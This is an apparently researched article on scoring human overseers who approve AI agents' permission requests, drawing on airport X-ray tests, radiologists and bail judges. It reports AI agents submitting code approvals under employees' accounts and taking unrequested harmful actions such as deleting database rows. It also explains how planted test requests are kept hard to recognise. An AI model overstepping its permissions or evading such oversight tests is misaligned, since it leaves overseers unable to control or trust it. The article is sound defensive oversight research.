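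The approval rate also depends on which requests still reach the user. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. A user who writes a narrow rule for harmless commands will see fewer easy prompts, so their approval rate may fall even though their judgment hasn't changed. A user with a broad rule may never be asked about a dangerous command. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions.

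An approval recorded under a person's name may have been submitted by an AI agent. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where coding agents worked through employees' accounts. In 71 cases, an agent submitted the approval that allowed new code into the main version of the product, and the platform recorded it exactly as it would a human approval. Nobody could determine afterwards what the employees themselves had decided.

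### What decision time reveals

Very short decision times can prove inattention, since nobody can read a long script in half a second. Otherwise, decision time is a poor guide to quality. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the fourth prompt were about five seconds faster than those with the third and caught at least as many unsafe requests. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each, and had a higher hit rate than the volunteers who took 16 seconds over the short description. Because their task was different, the comparison can't show which group was more attentive, but it does show that no single number of seconds identifies a careful decision.

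Logged review times may also include time the code spent waiting for a reviewer. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub, a platform for sharing software. It compared the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The median time from code submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was waiting, because reading one change does not take 13 hours.

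Meanwhile, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviewers' records, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people stop responding to something they see repeatedly.

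The main alternative explanation is that the agents' code got better, which Yu and colleagues did not measure directly. Better code would also lead to fewer comments and more approvals from the same reviewers, so that correlation can't distinguish the two explanations. Two other findings favour habituation. Approval rates for code by people fell in the same repositories, and a reviewer's experience predicted approvals better than the date did. If the agents had simply improved month by month, the date should have been the better predictor. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking new reviewers to judge a mix of early and late code without knowing when the agents wrote it.

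### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the damage done under manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A rating of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Unrequested harm rated 7 or higher occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

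This is the only evidence here about real harm, but it does not compare equally risky work. Users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because they are working on live systems. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, and the systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the amount of harm was the same. Rates per session or per action, for users doing similar work, would be more convincing.

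The figures also cannot be used to judge how good individual approvers were. A session with manual approval may include commands that ran without a prompt because a saved rule allowed them. Any harm from those commands comes from the user's settings, not from a decision about a particular request.

### What developers say about their own approvals

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. If careful readers usually spotted a clearly dangerous command, the hit rate in Anthropic's trial should have been closer to 50% than to 14%. The survey and the trial had different participants, so the comparison doesn't directly prove overconfidence, but self-reported care would be a weak basis for choosing overseers.

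Careful code review is not a reliable sign of careful approval either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate link. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to skip close review for four of the seven types, including destructive commands and reading secret files.

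Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

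Some of these approvals may be sensible. Reading every harmless request closely wastes time, and developers may rely on other safeguards. In the survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in Anthropic's usage data, new users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom. An overseer who stops the agent halfway through a bad task may prevent harm without pressing "No" on a permission prompt. A score based only on approvals and vetoes would not count that intervention. Only 20% of the developers surveyed kept any log or audit of what their agents did.

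### Adjusting for workload

The evidence that people become less careful with repetition comes from three kinds of source, each with a different weakness. Anthropic's trial compared different people at different points in a session. In the GitHub records, improvements in the code could also explain the trend. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful over time, but that figure relies on their memory and honesty. A flaw in one of these sources would not explain the results of the other two.

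Yan's experiment suggests that giving people fewer prompts may not make them more careful. One group wrote standing rules in advance that told the assistant to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and answered about 11 prompts each, while participants who decided on every action answered 18. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, the rule writers approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group with 18 prompts. The comparison isn't fully fair, because the rules determined which actions the rule writers saw and Yan recruited extra people for that group alone. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, or people who had written rules felt protected by them.

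Turan explores the effect of workload in a simulation. A program sends the riskier actions to a human reviewer and allows the rest. The reviewer's reliability, r, depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far, and C, the number they can handle before they tire:

r = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

If C is 25, for instance, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th on. The table shows the results for the same 125 actions.

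| Capacity, C | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the system lets through more danger when the person reviews everything. Turan states that this follows from the assumed formula and is not a finding about real people. The trial suggests that reviewers do get worse, as the formula assumes, but not that they start out perfect, since fresh testers caught only about 17%. Fitting the formula to people would require test cases at random points in many sessions.

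If workload has anything like the effect it had in the trial, raw hit rates will misrank overseers. For example, two people might both catch 17% of dangerous requests in the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that. If one answers 20 prompts per session and the other 200, and dangerous requests are spread evenly, the first will have a hit rate of 17% and the second 8%, although they would perform identically with the same workload.

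An organisation could correct for this by comparing each person with the average for the same point in a session. Suppose one overseer vetoes 3 of 20 dangerous test requests early in sessions, when the average overseer would veto 3.4. Another vetoes 2 of 20 after more than 50 prompts, when the average is 1. The second overseer vetoed fewer requests but did better relative to the average. With so few requests, the difference could be luck, because an average overseer would veto at least 2 of 20 at that later stage about 26% of the time.

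The adjusted score is useful for comparing people, but the unadjusted hit rate shows what share of dangerous actions gets through. If everyone's hit rate falls sharply after 50 prompts, the organisation needs to send overseers fewer requests, give them breaks or let software handle the routine requests. Individual overseers don't control these things, but they often do choose their own allow-rules. An overseer who saves a broad rule will answer fewer prompts and be less tired for the rest, so the organisation should count every dangerous command the rule lets through as a miss by that overseer.

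## Airport screeners scored on planted threats

Airports have scored individual screeners on planted cases for more than 20 years. Screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and clear or reject each bag, often within about six seconds (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). They hardly ever see a real bomb, and if they miss a weapon, they may never find out. Threat image projection (TIP) adds X-ray images of fictional weapons to the images of real bags, which gives screeners frequent test cases with known answers.

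TIP software usually adds an image of a weapon to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners who suspect a prohibited item press a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, they check the X-ray again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag itself. Each screener's score is the percentage of planted weapons they detect.

At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before they return to screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets a monthly target and retrains officers who miss it, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies.

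### How many images a score needs

Besides being reliable, a score must be valid, meaning it reflects the ability the employer wants to measure. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested both with four years of records from a European airport. The records covered about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners, and the software had planted weapons in 2.9% of bags.

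Their analysis treats each score as a true score plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from their true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

At a reliability of 0.8, real differences between screeners account for 80% of the variance in scores. The rest comes from luck, such as some screeners getting easier images.

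To estimate reliability, Buser and colleagues repeatedly split each screener's planted images into two random halves and correlated the hit rates in the two halves. Longer tests are more reliable because luck evens out, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its new reliability is:

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7, for example, raises its reliability to 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82. The formula was developed for standardised tests, whereas every screener sees different images, but its predictions closely matched the measured correlations. The table shows how many planted images each screener would need to see in half a year.

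| Reliability | Average over four years | First half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 357 | 728 |

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory training, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Screeners saw an average of 345 planted images per half-year. In the first half-year, about three quarters saw enough images for a reliability of 0.8. In the last half-year, only 18% did, and nobody saw enough for 0.9.

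Monthly scores are even less reliable. At the same pace, a screener would see about 58 planted images a month, which gives a reliability of about 0.5. TSA keeps its target secret, but if it were 80%, a screener with a true hit rate of 85% would fall below the target in about 15% of months by chance alone, and would have an 86% chance of having to retrain at least once a year.

### Why the score became less reliable

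The number of images needed doubled over the four years because screeners were finding more of the planted weapons. As the average hit rate rose past 90%, most scores clustered near the maximum, which psychologists call a ceiling effect.

A hypothetical example shows how this lowers reliability. Suppose screeners' true hit rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Over 100 images, luck adds a standard deviation of 4 points, so reliability is 36 ÷ (36 + 16), or 0.69. If the average rises to 95%, luck adds only about 2.2 points, but the true hit rates have less room to differ. If their standard deviation shrinks to 2 points, reliability falls to about 0.46. The scores are then worse at distinguishing better screeners from weaker ones, even though each score is more precise.

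The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed every weapon from four angles, and it replaced at least 10% of the images a year.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had earlier found a similar contrast between easy and hard images by comparing each screener's hit rates on even and odd days. The correlation was only 0.33 after seven months for 333 screeners of cabin bags, who found nearly all the planted weapons. It was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six for 74 screeners of checked bags, who had harder images. The checked-bag images also varied less by chance, because experts had prepared each combination of bag and bomb in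 advance.

Even that second score was less stable over longer periods. Screeners' scores for their first eight months correlated at 0.75 with their scores for the next eight, so a score that is reliable for one period can still predict the next less well.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. GAO reports that TSA also replaces images that officers almost always detect, and checks whether those they often miss are unrealistically difficult. But replacing images makes hit rates harder to compare across years, because a lower rate may only mean that the new images are harder.

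### Checking the score against real weapons

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting computer-generated images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. The data covered about 1,200 tests of roughly 470 screeners, who found the item 79% of the time.

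For each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score, the odds of finding the test item (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) were about 1.5 times as high. If a screener with an average score finds 79% of the items, one scoring a standard deviation higher would find about 85%, and one scoring a standard deviation lower would find about 72%. The difficulty of the test mattered more, with the odds in the hardest tests about an eighth of those in the easiest.

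Each TIP score included images from the six months after the covert test as well as the six months before, so the comparison was not strictly a prediction. The airport also discussed each test result with the screeners, which could have changed their later scores. Buser and colleagues cite another study that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert test results in one data set and no correlation in a second.

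Covert tests could not replace TIP for scoring individuals. Two screeners with detection rates of 85% and 72% would each need about 80 tests before the gap could be clearly distinguished from chance, but the screeners in this study had about 2.5 each. Those few tests per screener were still enough to check the TIP score across the whole group.

Hit rates were higher on planted images than in covert tests, so a screener who detects 90% of planted weapons will probably detect a smaller share of real ones. Unrealistic images are one likely reason. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 planted images, and estimated that 34% of the images at the airport looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely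 to put it. The problem affected 65% of weapons projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags.

Covert tests can be unrealistic too. In a 2015 trial at 40 airports, an outside contractor repeated tests that local TSA staff had been running, and screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. Local staff had struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognise. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) found that detection rates at checkpoints were still higher in local tests than in tests by headquarters staff. At one airport the local test coordinator stood at the checkpoint during tests, and at another a screener said the testers always used the same bag.

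A separate TSA inspection team worked harder to keep its tests secret. It told the airport's security director just before starting, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word would spread. It gave its testers detailed stories about the purpose of their trips. Its rules allowed it to exclude results from officers who had already faced the same item.

### Hits without false alarms

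TIP scores for cabin bags leave out false alarms. For bags without a planted weapon, the system at the airport Buser and colleagues studied counted only total rejections. Many of the rejected bags broke other rules, for example by containing too much liquid, so rejecting them was correct.

The omission matters because screeners differ greatly in how readily they raise an alarm. Among Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin screeners, the rate of alarms on bags without a planted weapon ranged from 0% to 19%. Suppose two screeners both detect 90% of planted weapons, but one raises false alarms on 1% of safe bags and the other on 19%. TIP would give them the same score, although their d′ would be 3.6 and 2.2 respectively.

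The covert tests also measure only hits, so part of their link with the TIP score could come from differences in how readily screeners call a bag suspicious. For checked bags, airports can also plant images of harmless bags, because the screeners work out of sight of the luggage. Half the planted images in Hofer and Schwaninger's second study were harmless, which gave a true false-alarm rate. This would not work at a cabin checkpoint, where screeners would notice that the bag on the screen was not the one on the belt.

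### How planted threats change the search

TIP also exists to help screeners find real weapons. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). The share is well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

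When targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, so much of the effect comes from a higher threshold for reporting a target. Some of that increase is sensible, because the best threshold rises as the base rate falls, according to the formula given earlier. But Donnelly and colleagues report that people also look at fewer objects before giving up and are less likely to recognise a target even when they look straight at it.

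The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead spread the extra targets, which they call probe trials, through the task, much as TIP does. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among misshapen Ls, and the T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 probe trials to 250 ordinary ones raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials, while false alarms remained rare.

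The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the probes showed one letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. In the fourth experiment, one letter appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. The hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the more common letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the less common one, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

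Eye tracking in the third experiment helped explain this. With probes, students looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted letter, but they showed no sign of inspecting more of the display. The fourth experiment showed that probes could work without feedback, probably because they made targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, since people who miss a probe would otherwise not know it was there.

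It's unclear how much of this applies to airports. Probes made up a quarter of the trials in the experiments with two letters, but planted weapons appear in only 1% to 4% of bags. Real weapons also vary much more than letters, so images of some guns might help people find other guns. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases led to no better cancer detection than having two people read each image.

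### Planting dangerous requests in an approval queue

The airport figures give a rough idea of how long it would take to score an overseer of AI agents. Someone who answers 200 requests a day, 3% of them planted, would see 6 planted requests a day. Their score would reach a reliability of 0.7 after about 21 working days, 0.8 after 36 and 0.9 after 80. If planted requests became as easy to spot as the airport's images in the last half-year, those times would rise to 32, 54 and 121 days. An overseer who answers 50 requests a day would take four times as long to score.

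These estimates assume that overseers differ from each other about as much as screeners do. If overseers' true hit rates were spread twice as widely, scoring them would take about a quarter as many planted requests. It would take more if nearly everyone missed nearly everything, which is possible given the 13.6% hit rate in Anthropic's trial. Scores would then bunch near zero and become less reliable, as they do when they bunch near the maximum.

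Planted requests would still be far more informative than real incidents. If an overseer had B's hit rate of 60%, 125 planted requests would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 9 percentage points. The 20 dangerous requests in B's own record could only place it between 36% and 81%.

An overseer's false-alarm rate may be easier to measure than an airport screener's. If only 0.2% of ordinary requests are dangerous, the overseer's veto rate on those requests is at most 0.2 percentage points above their false-alarm rate. But overseers also veto requests because the agent has misunderstood the task, just as screeners reject bags because of liquids, so the approval prompt would need separate buttons for "dangerous" and "not what I wanted".

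Planting threats could also make overseers too cautious. With 3% of the queue planted, dangerous requests would appear about 16 times as common as they really are. An overseer with B's skill who could not tell planted requests from real ones might choose the best threshold for that mixture. In the earlier model, they would then stop about 18 of the 20 dangerous requests per 10,000 real ones, instead of 10, but would also block about 2,000 safe requests instead of 160. The total loss would be about 2,100, compared with 665. People may not adjust that far, but an organisation should check whether vetoes of ordinary requests increase after it starts planting.

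#### Making planted requests realistic

A planted request has to suit the work the agent is doing. A command to wipe the customer database would look as odd during a spelling correction as a gun on top of a purse. Past incidents are a good source of requests because an agent actually proposed those actions. The files also have to match the prompt. If the danger is in a setup script, an overseer who opens the script must be able to find it, or the most careful overseers will be penalized for checking.

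In the airport images, weapons looked much more realistic inside bags than on loose items, which suggests hiding most of the dangerous steps inside longer scripts or plans. Riz à Porta and colleagues would keep some weapons on loose items so that screeners don't stop checking them. For the same reason, an organisation should also plant some dangerous steps as short, simple commands.

If most planted requests delete files, Becker and colleagues' results suggest that overseers will learn to look for deletions but may not get better at noticing data leaks. Their overall hit rate would then overstate how well they protect customer data. An organisation could report a separate hit rate for each kind of danger, but it would need to plant enough requests of each kind.

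#### Keeping them safe

The system must never carry out a planted request, even if the overseer approves it. The simplest safeguard is for the approval software to discard the request whatever the overseer decides, reveal that it was a test and then show the agent's real request. Airport screeners similarly take a second look at a bag after the fictional weapon disappears. The agent should not receive a veto of something it never proposed, because it might change its plans in response. The planted command could also point to a decoy folder, so that a software fault would destroy nothing of value.

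Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly assume a bag is safe when told that no weapon was planted in it. So when an overseer vetoes a real request, the message "this was not a test" should lead to an investigation, and the action should stay blocked during it.

#### Making them hard to recognise

Overseers would quickly learn to recognize planted requests by any clue from the software, such as a short delay or an unusual request number. TIP seems to have avoided this, since none of the nine screeners whom Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed had noticed clues outside the image. Repetition may be harder to avoid. With 6 planted requests a day, an overseer would see about 1,300 in a working year. One of the airport's libraries contained fewer images than that. Changing only the file names would not help much if the dangerous line in the script stayed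 the same.

Colleagues also talk to each other, so an organisation should avoid giving the same planted request to a whole team over several weeks. According to TSA's web page *Covert Testing*, when officers begin to detect the testers' methods consistently, the testers start again with harder ones. Approval software could randomly vary when each request appears and who receives it, and retire requests that overseers have begun to recognise.

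To check whether the scores are valid, the organisation would need its own covert tests. A separate team could set up an agent in an isolated copy of the organisation's systems, lead it to propose a dangerous action and send the request through the normal approval process. These tests should include dangers that the planted requests have never covered. If the organisation has several hundred overseers, a few tests per person could show, as at the airport, whether those with higher scores also stop more of these actions.

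## Comparing radiologists, judges and managers from their past decisions

Economists have used ordinary records to compare decision-makers in workplaces where cases reach people more or less at random. Over time, each person faces the same mix of cases, so differences in their decisions and in later outcomes come from the person or from luck rather than from the cases. Unlike planted requests and covert tests, this method doesn't require anyone to invent convincing dangers.

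From overseer B's log alone, B's hit rate could be anything from 0% to 97.5%. But if overseers A and B both received their requests at random from one queue, the 20 harms among A's 10,000 approvals show that about 20 requests in 10,000 are dangerous. B must then have received about 20 dangerous requests as well. B let 8 of them through and so stopped about 12, a hit rate of about 60%. The organisation gets this estimate without releasing or replaying any vetoed actions.

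The estimate of B's hit rate is very rough because there are so few incidents. Its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 85%. Even if we knew from many colleagues' records that the base rate was exactly 0.2%, the interval would still run from 21% to 83%.

### Missed pneumonia in 4.7 million X-rays

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) applies this reasoning to 4,663,840 chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which treats US military veterans. It covers 3,199 radiologists who read these X-rays between 1999 and 2015. An X-ray usually went to whoever was on call, so radiologists working at the same place and time should have received X-rays of similar patients.

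Doctors give antibiotics to patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and afterwards it is often impossible to tell whether a patient really had it. But a patient who goes home with undiagnosed pneumonia will eventually develop clear symptoms. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and received one between 12 hours and 10 days after the X-ray. The table shows how this corresponds to approvals.

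| Chest X-rays | Requests from an AI agent |
|---|---|
| The patient has pneumonia | The request is dangerous |
| The patient receives a diagnosis and antibiotics | The overseer vetoes the action |
| The patient goes home undiagnosed | The overseer approves the action |
| An undiagnosed patient returns with pneumonia | An approved action turns out to have done harm |
| Nobody learns whether a treated patient was ill | Nobody learns whether a vetoed action was dangerous |

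If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Each extra diagnosis could prevent at most one miss and could not cause one, so a graph of misses against diagnoses would have a slope between −1 and 0. Chan and colleagues found a slope of +0.29, meaning that radiologists missed about 29 more cases for every 100 extra diagnoses. Differences in threshold alone cannot produce that result, so the radiologists must have also differed in skill, with the less skilled ones diagnosing more patients.

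### Separating skill from threshold

To measure the two, Chan and colleagues used a model much like the one in signal detection theory. Each patient has an underlying degree of illness, which follows a normal curve, and has pneumonia if it exceeds a cutoff, ν. The radiologist sees a noisy version of it. Skill, α, is the correlation between the two, so a radiologist with an α of 1 would never make a mistake. The model assumes that radiologists know their own skill and choose the threshold that minimises the total cost of their errors. If a miss is β times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, that threshold is:

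τ = [ν − √(1 − α²) × z(β ÷ (1 + β))] ÷ α

The records give a diagnosis rate and a miss rate for each radiologist. These two rates and the share of patients who have pneumonia determine α and β. The model's estimate of that share is 5.1%, but the records alone only narrow it to between 1.5% and 7.4%.

Average skill was 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. The next table shows the model's results with these figures for two radiologists who weigh misses against unnecessary diagnoses in the same way and differ only in skill.

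| Share of all patients | Less skilled (α = 0.76) | More skilled (α = 0.93) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with pneumonia | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Diagnosed unnecessarily | 8.2% | 4.9% |
| Sent home with pneumonia | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses more people and still misses three times as many cases. In *Missed diagnoses*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the researchers work, Gentzkow says some doctors diagnose many patients "because they just aren't sure". An employer who took a high diagnosis rate as a sign of care would choose the less skilled radiologist.

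Someone with a high rate can also have good judgment. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an invented example of three judges who each hear 1,000 cases, in 600 of which the defendant was negligent. The strictest judge finds 590 defendants liable, 20 of them wrongly, while the most lenient finds 510 liable, 180 of them wrongly. An organisation can therefore learn little about an overseer's skill from their veto rate until it compares that rate with the harm caused by actions they approved.

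Requiring all radiologists to diagnose pneumonia at the same rate can lead to more missed cases. If the less skilled radiologist in the table had to diagnose pneumonia in only 9.5% of patients, the share sent home with it would rise from 1.5% to 1.9%. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the best single threshold for all radiologists would do more harm than good, because they would miss more cases. Combining the readings of two radiologists would remove 35% of the total harm from errors, but only if their mistakes were independent.

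Chan and colleagues also simulated giving every radiologist average skill, which would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. If all radiologists instead weighed missed diagnoses against false alarms in the same way, diagnosis rates would vary 29% less, but the variation in miss rates would not change significantly.

The more skilled radiologists tended to be older, to specialise more in chest X-rays, and to write shorter reports but spend longer on them. The rank of their medical school was hardly related to their skill. Radiologists with similar backgrounds still differed widely in skill, so a CV would be a poor substitute for records of their past decisions.

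### Bail judges

A judge who releases a defendant before trial resembles an overseer who approves an action. The 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues that named the selective labels problem compared judges with an algorithm using a method called contraction. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80. The researcher removes from the 90 the 10 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest, then compares the remaining 80 with the stricter judge's 80. The outcomes are known for everyone in both groups, and random assignment of defendants to judges makes the comparison fair. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) calls the method heuristic and reports that researchers using it found that algorithms could outperform some judges.

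The same variation in strictness can test how well judges choose whom to detain. If strict judges choose the additional detainees well, the extra people whom lenient judges release should be unusually risky. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found that they were not. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, crime rose about as much as if the lenient judges had picked the extra defendants at random. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a key problem was that judges treated noise as signal. The equivalent test for overseers would be whether the requests that only strict overseers veto are more dangerous than average.

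A decision that looks like a mistake may not be one, because researchers usually don't know how the judge weighed the possible harms or what else the judge knew. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which decisions can still reveal systematic mistakes, and derives a statistical test for detecting them. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. That figure is a minimum, so some of the other 80% may have made them too.

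### Judges who override an algorithm

Court records can also show what a person adds to an automatic risk rating. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured this for 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

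The researchers compared the defendants each judge released with those the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. Holding the rate fixed removes differences in threshold. But judges had detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so those people's outcomes were missing. To account for this, the researchers took everyone below a given risk score, plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates how often the whole group would have missed court or been arrested again. They repeated this for a range of risk scores. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) had used judges' random assignment in a similar way to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York City.

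An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Among the people they released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone.

These findings depended on random assignment. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed that none of the detained defendants would have offended or that all of them would, which would have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

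The better judges made better use of facts that the algorithm ignored, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. They did not override the algorithm significantly more or less often than the others. The weaker judges overreacted to vivid cases. Two work periods after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they were releasing about 12 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The better judges showed no such drop.

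Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse hires, as Angelova and colleagues report. An employer could therefore have learned something from a manager's override rate, but a court could have learned little from a judge's. Angelova and colleagues also report that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. An organisation should find out whether overrides improve outcomes in its own work before treating a high or low number as a fault.

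The organisation could do this for overseers with the method used for the judges. For overseer B, it would estimate how much harm would have got through if the automatic check had vetoed the 312 requests that the check rated riskiest, and compare that with B's 8 misses.

A score based on past decisions depends on the recommendations the overseer saw. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that judges have less to fear from a mistake when they can put some of the blame on the algorithm. An overseer who approves a dangerous request marked "low risk" might have vetoed the same request without the label.

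### Newer methods for missing outcomes

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* gives a formula for the average risk of all cases, including those without outcomes. For two overseers who draw from the same queue, it reduces to:

base rate = (A's harm rate − B's harm rate) ÷ (A's approval rate − B's approval rate)

Both harm rates are shares of all requests, including vetoed ones. For A and B, the formula gives (0.20% − 0.08%) ÷ (100% − 96.88%), or 3.8%, although the true base rate is 0.2%. The 3.8% is instead the share of dangerous requests among the 312 that A approved and B would have vetoed. The formula works only if the requests on which overseers differ are as dangerous, on average, as other requests of the same recorded type. Overseers with any skill will violate that condition, because they veto the more dangerous requests.

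The paper calls the conditions for an exact answer overly strong and also derives limits that hold without them. For each overseer, the base rate must be at least the observed harm rate and at most that rate plus the veto rate. B's record puts the base rate between 0.08% and 3.2%, and A's puts it at 0.2%, allowing for chance variation. A team therefore learns most about the base rate from the members who veto least.

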